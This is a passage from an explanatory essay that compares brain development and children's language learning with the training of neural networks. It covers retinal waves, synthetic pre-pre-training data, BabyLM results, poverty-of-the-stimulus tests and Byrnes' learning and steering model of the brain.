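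The experiment shows that the brain's overall layout doesn't depend on neurotransmitter release. It can't show whether the second and third stages of retinal waves are needed, because the mice died before those stages began. The brains may still have had some electrical activity, since some neurons also pass current through direct contacts, which carry part of the earliest retinal waves.

Finer wiring can also develop without much signalling. In *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission*, Sando, Bushong and colleagues (2017) studied neurons in the mouse hippocampus that had developed with almost no release of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. The neurons had smaller branches or made fewer contacts in some areas, but they mostly connected to their usual partners.

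Brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, let researchers study neural activity without sensory input. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded bursts of activity in eight human organoids, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On average, 28% of the recorded neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these neurons fired in a fairly consistent order. The order disappeared when the researchers randomised the timing of the firing in their data but kept the average firing rates the same.

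Mouse organoids and slices of newborn mouse cortex also produced such sequences. Flat cultures of mouse cortical neurons did not, even though the neurons have normal mouse genes. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how development arranges the cells in three dimensions.

UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025) presents the firing sequences as a sign that the brain comes with instructions for interacting with the world. That goes beyond the recordings, which don't connect any sequence to anything outside the organoid, although a brain might later use a repeated firing order to represent something. The organoid's own bursts of activity could also have changed its connections over several months, so it may have trained itself even without senses.

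### The cost of a generator

A source of training data can take far less information to specify than the wiring it helps to produce. Godfrey and Swindale (2007), in *Retinal Wave Behavior through Activity-Dependent Refractory Periods*, simulated retinal waves using three assumptions about amacrine cells, a type of neuron in the retina. The cells sometimes become active spontaneously, they connect to their neighbours, and those that receive more input while active take longer to recover. These assumptions are enough to produce waves that start in random places and don't repeat. The same assumptions apply to every amacrine cell, so a larger retina doesn't need a longer description.

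Pandey and colleagues used Godfrey and Swindale's simulator, with settings for chicks, to produce 160,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, or about 655 million pixels in total. Fifty settings of 16 bits each would take 800 bits, plus a short program. The smallest network they trained on the images had 23 million weights, or 46 MB at 16 bits per weight. Listing those weights would fill more than half of the constrained DNA in the human genome.

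The saving follows from Kolmogorov complexity. Let *w* be the trained weights, *g* the generator, *l* the learning rule together with the network's layout, and *r* the random numbers used along the way. Then

*K*(*w*) ≤ *K*(*g*) + *K*(*l*) + *K*(*r*) + *c*,

where *c* covers a few bits of overhead. The inequality holds because anyone with *g*, *l* and *r* could repeat the training and get the same weights. In an animal, chance supplies *r*, so the genome only has to provide *g* and *l*.

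The inequality also implies that training on self-generated data can't add information about the world beyond what selection has already built into the generator and the learning rule. Such training saves space in the genome, but the animal needs time and energy to generate the data and learn from it.

### Networks trained on simulated waves

In *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) called this process "innate learning". They proposed that the visual system learns in much the same way before and after the eyes open, first from its own activity and then from images. If so, the genome needs only one learning rule for both stages. Their model learned to detect edges after training on simulated spontaneous activity.

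Pandey and colleagues trained vision transformers on their simulated waves with the same rule they used in their chick experiments, which is that the network should represent images close together in time similarly. Early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines. Later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and their units responded to larger areas of the image. This organisation is similar to that of newborn visual systems and is absent from untrained transformers.

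When the experimenters shuffled the order of the frames, none of this structure developed. The smooth movement of the waves must therefore have made the difference. Their lack of colour might by itself have made the network ignore colour, but the shuffled frames had no colour either.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, but this conclusion depends on ignoring what produces the retinal waves. An animal's genes build the retina that generates them, whereas in this study a simulator did. The experimenters also chose the learning rule, as in the chick experiments. The results do make it less likely that genes have to specify each edge detector separately.

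*Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023) trained a convolutional network on simulated and recorded retinal waves, then tested it on natural images. The training clearly improved the network's ability to recognise an object that had moved to a different part of the picture, but only slightly improved ordinary image classification.

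The benefit seems larger for motion. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested networks on predicting what a mouse would see as it ran down a corridor, and then on making predictions for real footage. TUM (2025) reports that the networks trained on waves first did best in both tests. One would expect this if waves mainly convey how images move, since they contain no information about what cats or aeroplanes look like.

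### Synthetic sequences before text

Language models can also benefit from training on artificial data before ordinary pre-training. This extra stage is sometimes called pre-pre-training. In an early example, *Injecting structural hints* (2023) trained models on artificial languages, each with a single structural rule, and then on limited amounts of English, Japanese or Basque. The aim was to give each model a known inductive bias and see how the bias affected learning.

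In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) compared several such languages, made up of brackets or repeated strings. The most useful had many types of bracket. Every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in "( [ ) ]". A model with a billion weights normally needed 1.63 billion tokens of text to reach a certain loss. After training on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer, so each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

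*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used data that look even less like language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. In a *neural* cellular automaton, a small neural network computes the update. Lee and colleagues used a 12 by 12 grid, with ten possible states for each cell, and an update network with about 600 weights. They chose new random weights for every sequence and never trained them.

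The language model received the grid as a series of two-by-two patches and had to predict the next one. Since each sequence followed a new rule, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier patches. An ordinary processor can generate the dataset of 164 million tokens within minutes.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on text by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, perplexity on web text fell from 14.66 to 13.82, which lowers the loss by about 0.085 bits per token. In the main results across web text, mathematics and code, perplexity was 4 to 6% lower and training converged 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, counting the synthetic tokens.

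Replacing the automata with the same amount of ordinary text gave almost no benefit on web text. Even with 1.6 billion tokens of text in this first stage, the resulting model's perplexity was about 5% worse than that of the model first trained on automata.

Gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the share solved in a single attempt did not improve. The largest run trained a model with 3 billion weights on 98 billion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-V4* used over 300 times as many tokens, so the effect at the scale of leading models is unknown.

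### What the models kept

The benefit of training on automata seems to come from more than putting the weights into a convenient range. Lee and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by copying only simple statistics of the automaton-trained weights into a new network. Perplexity fell from 17.83 to 17.77, whereas keeping the trained weights lowered it to 16.32. Hu and colleagues also found that training on random strings made later language learning worse, so not just any training helps. A convenient range can still speed up learning, since Shuvaev and colleagues' shuffled network learned faster than usual despite starting without any skill.

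Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Lee and colleagues found that resetting these layers to random values before training on text reduced the benefit more than resetting any other part of the model. Resetting the layers that process each token separately improved results on web text, apparently because these layers had stored patterns specific to the automata, but made little difference on code.

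The attention layers learned, among other things, a simple way of using context. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B, which lets the model predict that B will follow again. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many attention heads behaving this way after automaton training as in random networks. About 1% of the heads in a random network meet their threshold, so roughly a fifth of the heads in the trained models did. Induction heads contribute to in-context learning and contain no facts about language.

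Hu and colleagues found evidence that models keep using what they learned from brackets after training on text. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket task, then trained the model on text and removed the other half. The reduced model performed better than models that kept a random half, though worse than the full model. Artificial strings that copied the frequencies of short bracket sequences, but not the rule that every bracket must close, were less useful than real bracket strings.

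So the models seem to have learned methods for finding and tracking patterns. But the choice of generator still matters. Automata whose output was hard to compress helped most with web text, which is itself harder to compress than code, while more regular automata helped most with code. Training on a language in which the second half of each string copied the first made Hu and colleagues' models worse. Even useful bracket languages did harm when the models were trained on them too much.

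In these experiments, people chose the generator by checking which one helped with text. In animals, natural selection would have to make this choice, by favouring those whose spontaneous activity prepared them well for what they later encountered. A few mutations may be enough to adjust the direction or frequency of a wave, so natural selection could improve the training data even though it is slow.

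### How far this resembles pre-training

This stage closely resembles pre-training in form. A general learning rule extracts patterns from a large amount of data before the learner has any particular task, and later learning starts from the resulting connections. The edge and motion detectors that form this way are innate in the sense used here, since they develop without the animal seeing any edges or motion, but an engineer would call the process that produces them training.

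But this training happens within one lifetime, and each mouse has to repeat it because the connections it produces aren't inherited. Mice inherit the means to build the retina and the learning rule, which correspond to Lee and colleagues' choice of automaton and training method. That fits the evolution-as-design view. The training also gives reason to drop an assumption that often goes with that view, that a brain without sensory experience must be close to random in its fine detail.

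A newborn brain can thus look pre-trained without having inherited trained weights. However, pre-training on text gives a model information about the world that its designers didn't have to supply, and retinal waves can't give an animal such information.

Similar activity occurs outside the visual system. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* lists the cochlea, spinal cord, cerebellum, hippocampus and neocortex among the places where spontaneous patterns may guide development. Given Lee and colleagues' results, some of this activity could conceivably prepare a human brain for long sequences such as speech, but this is still speculation.

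## Learning language from a hundred million words

A child has to learn English words, and everything that distinguishes English grammar from Japanese, from other people rather than from activity before birth. In his poverty of the stimulus argument, Chomsky claimed that part of grammar must still be innate.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, break the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

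1. To learn a language, a child has to find the correct rules among many possible ones.
2. The sentences the child hears are limited and messy, and they fit many incorrect rules as well as the correct ones.
3. Children reliably find the correct rules anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same sentences.
5. Children must therefore have innate preferences, specific to language, that guide them to the correct rules.

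English questions are the standard example. To turn "The dog is barking" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary in the sentence or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both give the same result here, but they differ when the subject contains its own auxiliary, as in "The dog that can swim is barking". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim is barking?", while moving the main one produces "Is the dog that can swim barking?" The incorrect rule looks simpler because it only requires going through the words in order. The correct rule requires treating "the dog that can swim" as a single phrase.

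In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged about four and a half and older consistently followed the structural rule. Younger children made other mistakes, such as saying an auxiliary twice, but none clearly moved the wrong auxiliary.

Sentences that could teach them the difference are rare. By one count, they make up fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in a mixture of speech and simple texts. Still, if sentences average ten words, a child who hears 10 million words hears a million sentences, and 0.22% of those is 2,200 examples. The contraction "wanna" is a better case for nativists. English speakers can turn "Who do you want to kiss?" into "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they can't turn "Who do you want to laugh?" into "Who do you wanna laugh?" Parents don't explain this to children, but by about age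 four, children judge such sentences as adults do.

Steps 2 and 5 of the argument are the easiest to dispute. Children may get plenty of indirect evidence, because many other sentences treat "the dog that can swim" as a unit (for example, "it" can replace the whole phrase). And a child might prefer rules about phrases for reasons unrelated to language, since people also break actions into steps and sub-steps, and objects into parts.

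### What the genome would have to contain

Anything that children inherit for language has to work for all languages. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a personal page at Wellesley College, points out that genes don't vary with the language people speak. A Korean baby who grows up in a French family learns French as other French children do. The genome therefore can't contain a vocabulary, or any rule on which languages differ. It could contain a preference for rules about phrases, or a short list of options for the child to choose from, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects.

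Preferences like these need very little DNA. Choosing the structural rule for questions over the word-order rule takes one bit, if the brain already groups words into phrases. Worden's strict limit on selection, which allows about one kilobyte of new brain design in two million years, leaves room for several thousand such choices, so it doesn't rule out an innate grammar of this kind. The ability to represent phrases at all could take many more bits, but nobody knows how many, or how much of that ability other primates already had.

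### Children with no language to copy

The most striking evidence that children contribute something of their own to language comes from deaf children who had no language to learn. Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, but the children developed their own sign language.

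Younger children who joined later made the sign language more systematic. In 2004 Ann Senghas and colleagues asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. When Nicaraguans who could hear told the story, their gestures showed the rolling and the downward path in a single movement, as did the signs of many of the earliest signers. Signers who arrived later mostly made one sign for "roll" and another for "down". Splitting an event into parts and combining signs for them is basic to every known language, and these children did it more than the people they learned from.

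When hearing parents don't sign, their deaf children often invent gestures at home, known as homesign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues compared such children in the United States and Taiwan. The children put their gestures in consistent orders, and the two groups' gesture systems resembled each other more than they resembled the gestures of the children's own mothers.

But no homesigner has invented a full language alone. Nicaraguan Sign Language needed a community and several successive groups of young children, so some of its structure may come from repeated transmission. In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby and colleagues taught adults an artificial language with random words for moving shapes, then taught each person's imperfect version to the next. After ten rounds, the words had regular parts for features such as colour and movement, although nobody had deliberately designed them. Unlike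 the Nicaraguan children, these adults already spoke a language, but the experiment still shows that a weak preference in each learner can grow into a strong regularity over several generations of learners, without any genetic change.

The consistent location of language in the brain doesn't show that the genome puts any grammar there. Much the same frontal and temporal areas respond to language in nearly everyone, usually on the left, and in 2022 Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues confirmed this for speakers of 45 languages. But monkeys' face patches also form in consistent places, apparently through seeing faces. Reading is too recent for evolution to have prepared an area for it, yet literate people develop one that recognises written words, in about the same place whatever their script. Children who lose the usual language areas to a stroke around birth can develop language in the matching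 areas on the right. So the genome seems to provide connections that make some areas a good place for language.

### BabyLM

The amount of language children hear varies a great deal between families. Yang and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 60 million words by the age of five. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of fewer than 100 million by the age of thirteen, an average of at most about 21,000 words a day.

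BabyLM limits training text to 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in its smaller one. Since 2024, entrants have been free to choose their own texts. At first, entrants could also train their models on the texts as many times as they liked. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new cap on total training words, counting repeats, of a billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, which usually allows ten passes through the data. The organisers considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions too unlike childhood. The 2026 round added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese.

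The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 89%. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81.2% when trained on 10 million words and 86.1% when trained on 100 million, 2.5 points below people.

That result needs some qualification because GPT-BERT learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words from the text on either side, which a listener can't do in the middle of a sentence. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* gives 75% for the best model trained only to predict the next word on 100 million words. Also, only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and a third of the text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language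 model trained on far more language than any child encounters.

In 2025, no entry in the main track beat GPT-BERT on the language tests, even though the organisers had retrained it under the new cap. The best entry averaged 58.4, and the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3 with a method that hid the words the model was worst at predicting.

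By September 2026, an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine led the smaller track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports its score as 42.25, averaged over nine measures, including how well a model's predictions match human reading times. The ten leading entries listed in the paper scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, well below GPT-BERT's 81% two years earlier. The cap on rereading probably explains part of the difference, although these entries led on the overall average, not on grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the leaderboard with 100 million words was 80.75% in early May.

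Some results from the competition are awkward for both sides of the debate. Hu and colleagues compared the methods entrants used in 2024 and found that new training objectives, new architectures and better-chosen texts were each associated with scores 3.5 to 5 points higher, while attempts to build in knowledge of linguistics were associated with scores about 7 points lower. The most popular idea, presenting easy sentences before hard ones, didn't reliably help. Training on speech to children gave no consistent advantage over Wikipedia, and no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the last result as one reason for dropping the separate picture track.

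The models learn more than the broad patterns of grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that models from the 2024 round learned many specific constructions, including some that look identical. For example, in "so happy that I cried" the happiness causes the crying, but in "so happy that she came" it doesn't cause her to come.

These models are much weaker on meaning. On a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gets 50%, GPT-BERT scored 58.4%, and two years later the best main-track score in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) was 59.54%. Charpentier and colleagues also found that such small models couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in their input. This ability requires induction heads, which normally appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text, although the artificial sequences in the previous section can produce them much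 sooner.

### The test on questions

BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in ordinary text, so it doesn't test the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument very directly. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues built a test from four of the constructions that nativists cite. They also stripped some of their training texts of every sentence that directly illustrates the correct rules, leaving only indirect evidence. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

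| | Five-word model, 10M words | Transformer, 10M | Transformer, 50M | Transformer, 100M | GPT-2, 40 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an auxiliary in the subject | 61 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| What "himself" and "herself" refer to | 45 | 53 | 65 | 73 | 78 |
| Phrases that question words can't move out of | 58 | 68 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| "Wanna" | 77 | 78 | 85 | 92 | 44 |

(The 10M and 50M texts had no direct examples. The 100M text kept them.)

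With 10 million words and no direct examples, the transformer was above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that innate syntax is not the only way to learn them. The five-word model's results seem to weaken that claim. It predicts each word from only the previous four and cannot represent phrases, yet it did about as well as the transformer on "wanna" and better on questions. A score slightly above chance can therefore come from familiar word sequences. The results for "himself" and movement are more persuasive, because there the transformer clearly beat the five-word model and kept improving with more text.

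Questions remain the best case for nativists. The transformer got no better at them with more data, and at 100 million words its results were no longer distinguishable from guessing. Restoring the direct examples to the smaller texts didn't help either. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), networks trained on 9.6 million words of parents' conversations with children also failed to follow the structural rule. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored over 90% on every part of the test by Yang and colleagues. So a network can learn the distinction, but perhaps only from much more text than a child gets.

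They also tried adding three kinds of bias: earlier training on nested brackets, attention that follows the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a short memory that gradually lengthens. All three improved grammar overall, but none consistently helped with these four constructions. So a bias towards structure isn't enough by itself, and its details evidently matter.

### Words and what they refer to

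Text leaves out what children see while people talk to them. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking life, from a camera the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to give similar lists of numbers to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and dissimilar lists to frames and words that didn't go together. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. With pictures of objects from outside the recordings, it was right only about 35% of the time.

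This is good evidence that a child could start learning nouns without any inborn word meanings. As in the chick experiments, the network needed only a rule that things that occur together belong together. But adults had already transcribed the speech into separate words, and the network ignored word order, so the experiment isn't evidence about how children learn grammar.

### Impossible languages

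If people have innate preferences about grammar, they should find some languages unlearnable, or at least very unnatural. No known language, for example, has a rule that depends on counting words. In the early 1990s Neil Smith and colleagues worked with Christopher, a man who had learned many languages despite serious difficulties with everyday tasks. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) recounts how they taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, an invented language with impossible features. He learned Berber easily, but neither he nor the ordinary volunteers worked out an Epun rule that attached a marker to the third word of the sentence.

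Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones, and so we can't learn anything about human language from them. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of the BabyLM text. Some versions scrambled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme. Another moved the marker for singular or plural verbs four words to the right. The models learned unaltered English most efficiently, and they did better when the marker was next to the verb than when they had to count to find it.

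Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the easier rule doesn't involve phrases. A model can put a marker next to a verb without knowing where any phrase begins or ends. A better test would compare the counting rule with one that depends on phrases, such as placing the marker after the verb and its whole object. This seems right, so the experiment shows a preference for nearby words more clearly than a preference for human-like grammar.

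Other critics dispute what the scrambled languages show. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) emphasises that the models learned several of them easily, which people presumably couldn't. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that the ranking of languages by impossibility is arbitrary, because linguists have no solid theory of what is impossible. The second criticism also weakens the first, because it is hard to fault a model for learning an impossible language without knowing which languages are impossible.

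Even so, a network with no inherited grammar had more difficulty learning the counting rule, so the absence of such rules from human languages need not mean that the genome forbids them. Mild difficulty might be enough to explain their absence if each generation slightly reshapes the language it passes on, as in Kirby's experiment.

### Distilling a prior into a network

The networks described so far started with random weights or fairly general biases. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a specific set of biases about language before exposing it to any. They did this in three steps.

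They first defined the expectations. A Bayesian learner gives every possible language *h* a prior probability *P*(*h*) before it sees any data *d*, and then updates it according to

*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*).

Languages that would make the observed sentences likely gain probability, but a language with a very low prior needs a lot of evidence to become probable. The languages here were sets of strings of letters, built from a short list of operations such as joining two pieces, choosing between them, repeating a piece any number of times, or copying it elsewhere in the string. For example, an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B gives ACF, ACCB, ACCCF and so on. Repetition models phrases such as "under the vase on the table in the library". Languages that need fewer operations have higher priors.

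They then drew thousands of languages at random from this prior, and example strings from each language.

The last step was meta-learning, which trains a network to be good at learning. A copy of the network, with starting weights θ, trains on some strings from one language. In its simplest form, with a single training step, the copy's new weights are

θ′ = θ − α∇*L*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(θ),

where *L*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is the loss on those strings and α sets the size of the step. The copy then takes a test on other strings from the same language, and its loss there, *L*ₜₑₛₜ, determines how the *original* starting weights change:

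θ ← θ − β∇*L*ₜₑₛₜ(θ′).

The gradient in this second formula is taken with respect to θ, so it measures how a different starting point would have changed the result *after* learning. Training then discards the copy and repeats the cycle with another language. After 25,000 rounds, the starting weights suit languages that are likely under the prior, without encoding any particular one.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 new languages. It learned them from about as few examples as a Bayesian program that works directly with symbols, while the same network with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program could take up to seven days.

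They then trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, more than the Bayesian program could handle. Its perplexity was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for a network with random starting weights, a difference of only about 0.006 bits per word. The prior helped more when data were scarce. With a small network and a thirty-second of the text (about 270,000 words), it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, or 0.16 bits per word. The network with the prior also did better on deeply nested sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as one would expect from a prior that includes repetition. On one of the grammar tests, though, its advantage nearly disappeared when the nested sentences were left out (73.3% against 73.2%).

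### How good a model of inheritance this is

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing how an inherited language bias could work. The bias mainly reduces how much data the learner needs. It doesn't favour English over Japanese, and it leaves the vocabulary to be learned. The outer loop of meta-learning judges starting weights by how well the network does after learning, much as evolution would presumably favour children who learn whatever language surrounds them. McCoy and Griffiths contrast this with pre-training, which gives a network knowledge and affects its biases only as a side effect. Ordinary pre-training didn't work well when they tried it as a substitute.

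The starting weights would be too large to inherit. The largest network has two layers of 1,024 units, so it has about 17 million weights, which take up 34 MB at 16 bits each. They would fill around half of the constrained DNA in the human genome. But the list of operations and their probabilities probably takes no more than a few thousand bits. If a genome could encode something equivalent, development would have to turn it into connections, perhaps by training on self-generated activity as the visual system does. Nobody has found such a process for language, and McCoy and Griffiths say they use meta-learning as a tool, not as a theory of where human biases come from.

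The designers also built in a lot by hand. They chose the operations because human languages seem to use similar ones, and they gave shorter descriptions a higher probability. They supplied ready-made symbols, whereas a baby has to find words in a stream of sound. They used an older type of network, the LSTM, because the method worked less well with transformers. So the experiment shows that a network can hold a useful language bias, but not whether humans have this bias or how evolution would have found it.

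Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, deny that the network has a prior. They argue that it only has a good starting point, because nothing in the later training penalises unlikely languages. When they trained it for longer than the original 6 to 15 passes, it began to overfit, fitting its examples more closely while getting worse on new strings. They also point out that the original score counted only the 25 most common strings of each language. On a language where every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, a network that had seen up to 16 As could predict the correct ending for strings with up to 38 As, whereas the Bayesian program can do so for any number.

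This is a serious objection to calling the network Bayesian, but a weaker one to using it as a model of people. People can't match up 38 As and Bs by ear either, and they get lost in sentences with three or four clauses nested inside one another. The overfitting came from going over the same 10 or 100 strings dozens of times, whereas children keep hearing new sentences. The overfitting still leaves a gap in the account, because children keep learning for years without anyone choosing the right moment to stop, so an inherited bias has to survive long training or be renewed in some way.

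### How much has to be specific to language

A nativist can make a strong case from these results. Five-year-olds use sentence structure to form questions after hearing perhaps 10 to 50 million words, while a transformer trained on 100 million still performs at about chance. Deaf children in Nicaragua added structure that was mostly missing from the signing they learned from. The general biases that researchers have added to networks don't close the gap, and the one network that learned its languages at anything like a child's speed had repetition and copying built into its prior. On this view, learning-first researchers keep finding that the learner needs a bias towards phrases and nested rules, but they won't call that bias innate grammar.

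The learning-first case is also strong. Networks with no grammar built in score within a few points of people on a broad test after training on 100 million words, and they learn some supposedly unlearnable rules from indirect evidence alone. They do this without sight, a body, anyone to talk to, or anything they want to say. Languages have also had thousands of generations to adapt to children. Rules that children found hard to learn would have disappeared, so the fit between grammar and the child's mind could come from changes in languages rather than from genes for grammar. Perhaps the child's advantage is a better general learning ability that groups everything, not just language, into parts within parts.

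The evidence seems to require that children start with a strong drive to communicate and something that makes rules about phrases easy to learn. It doesn't require the genome to contain any particular rule of grammar, and what children start with could be small. That fits the evolution-as-design view or the in-between view much better than evolution as pre-training, because pre-training mostly gives a language model knowledge of particular languages and the world, and a child's genes can't supply that knowledge.

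We don't yet know whether the preference for phrases is specific to language. An experiment could test this by distilling a prior from something other than language, such as sequences of actions or the layout of visual scenes, and checking whether the network then learns English questions from 50 million words. If it did, nativists would lose their best remaining example of innate knowledge specific to language.

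## Instincts and rewards: what a small genome could specify

Inheriting a drive to communicate is different from inheriting knowledge of grammar. Like hunger or fear, the drive affects what a child tries to do, and so what the child learns. A genome could therefore shape an adult mind considerably by specifying what an animal wants, even if nearly all of the animal's knowledge came from experience.

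Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, applies this idea to the whole brain in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which starts without useful content, and a Steering Subsystem, whose circuits do particular jobs from the start. The Steering Subsystem runs reflexes and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes offers this model as an alternative to the idea that evolution pre-trained the cortex.

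### Learning and steering

The Learning Subsystem consists mainly of the cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum (which helps select actions), the amygdala (which is involved in fear and other emotions), and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, the cerebellum about 10%, and the whole subsystem over 90%. His estimate for the subsystem was 96% until 2024, when he decided that the thalamus and a structure called the pallidum don't clearly belong in it. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

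Byrnes says a brain region is "learning from scratch" if its output is at first no more helpful to the animal than random signals, and becomes useful as the region learns. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale connections and settings such as how fast each area learns. Even a cortex with a different learning rule in each of 50,000 patches would fit the definition.

A region can also learn from scratch without learning from the outside world. Suppose a young bird's brainstem can recognise a good song but can't produce one. The rest of its brain could learn to sing by trial and error, with the brainstem supplying rewards for good singing. The song would be learned, but it would also be innate in the sense used here, because the bird never needed to hear another bird.

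In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the code for specific practical rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return from Texas. In an animal, one rule might raise goosebumps in the cold. Another might respond to a food shortage by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing growth and fertility. Differences in rewards help explain why similar learning methods produce different animals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human brainstem rewards high social status.

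The division also explains why mammals process vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus of the midbrain. Byrnes sees a purpose in this duplication, which the neuroscientist David Linden considers a sign of clumsy design. A mouse needs to run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird, and can't safely learn this by trial and error. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't connect its bird-detecting neurons to the escape circuit, because learning determines which neurons those will be. The mouse therefore needs a separate detector with a fixed position. It also needs the cortex to learn things that no genome could specify, such as the smell of one particular tree.

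The Steering Subsystem can change with experience too, but mostly by adjusting a few settings. For example, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it wins several fights. Byrnes describes this as little more than a counter, whereas the cortex has billions or trillions of adjustable connections.

### The case for a cortex that starts without content

If the cortex has no useful content at first, other parts of the brain must produce whatever a newborn does well. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He also warns that evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and bursts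 of music can also make newborns stick out theirs. A three-month-old has also already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

Another argument rests on the uniformity of the cortex, discussed earlier with the rewired ferrets. If all areas share much the same circuit, Byrnes can't see how they could come to do such different jobs without learning them. The alternative, that each area inherits its own detailed pattern of connection strengths, would take up much more of the genome. How much more is hard to calculate if, as Mitchell and Cheney argue, a genome only has to specify a range of acceptable brains.

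Byrnes also points to granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to combine incoming signals in many different ways before passing them on. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. He argues that their exact connections probably form at random, because the genome has no room to list them. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the connections are random, the neurons that receive the combined signals have to learn what they mean.

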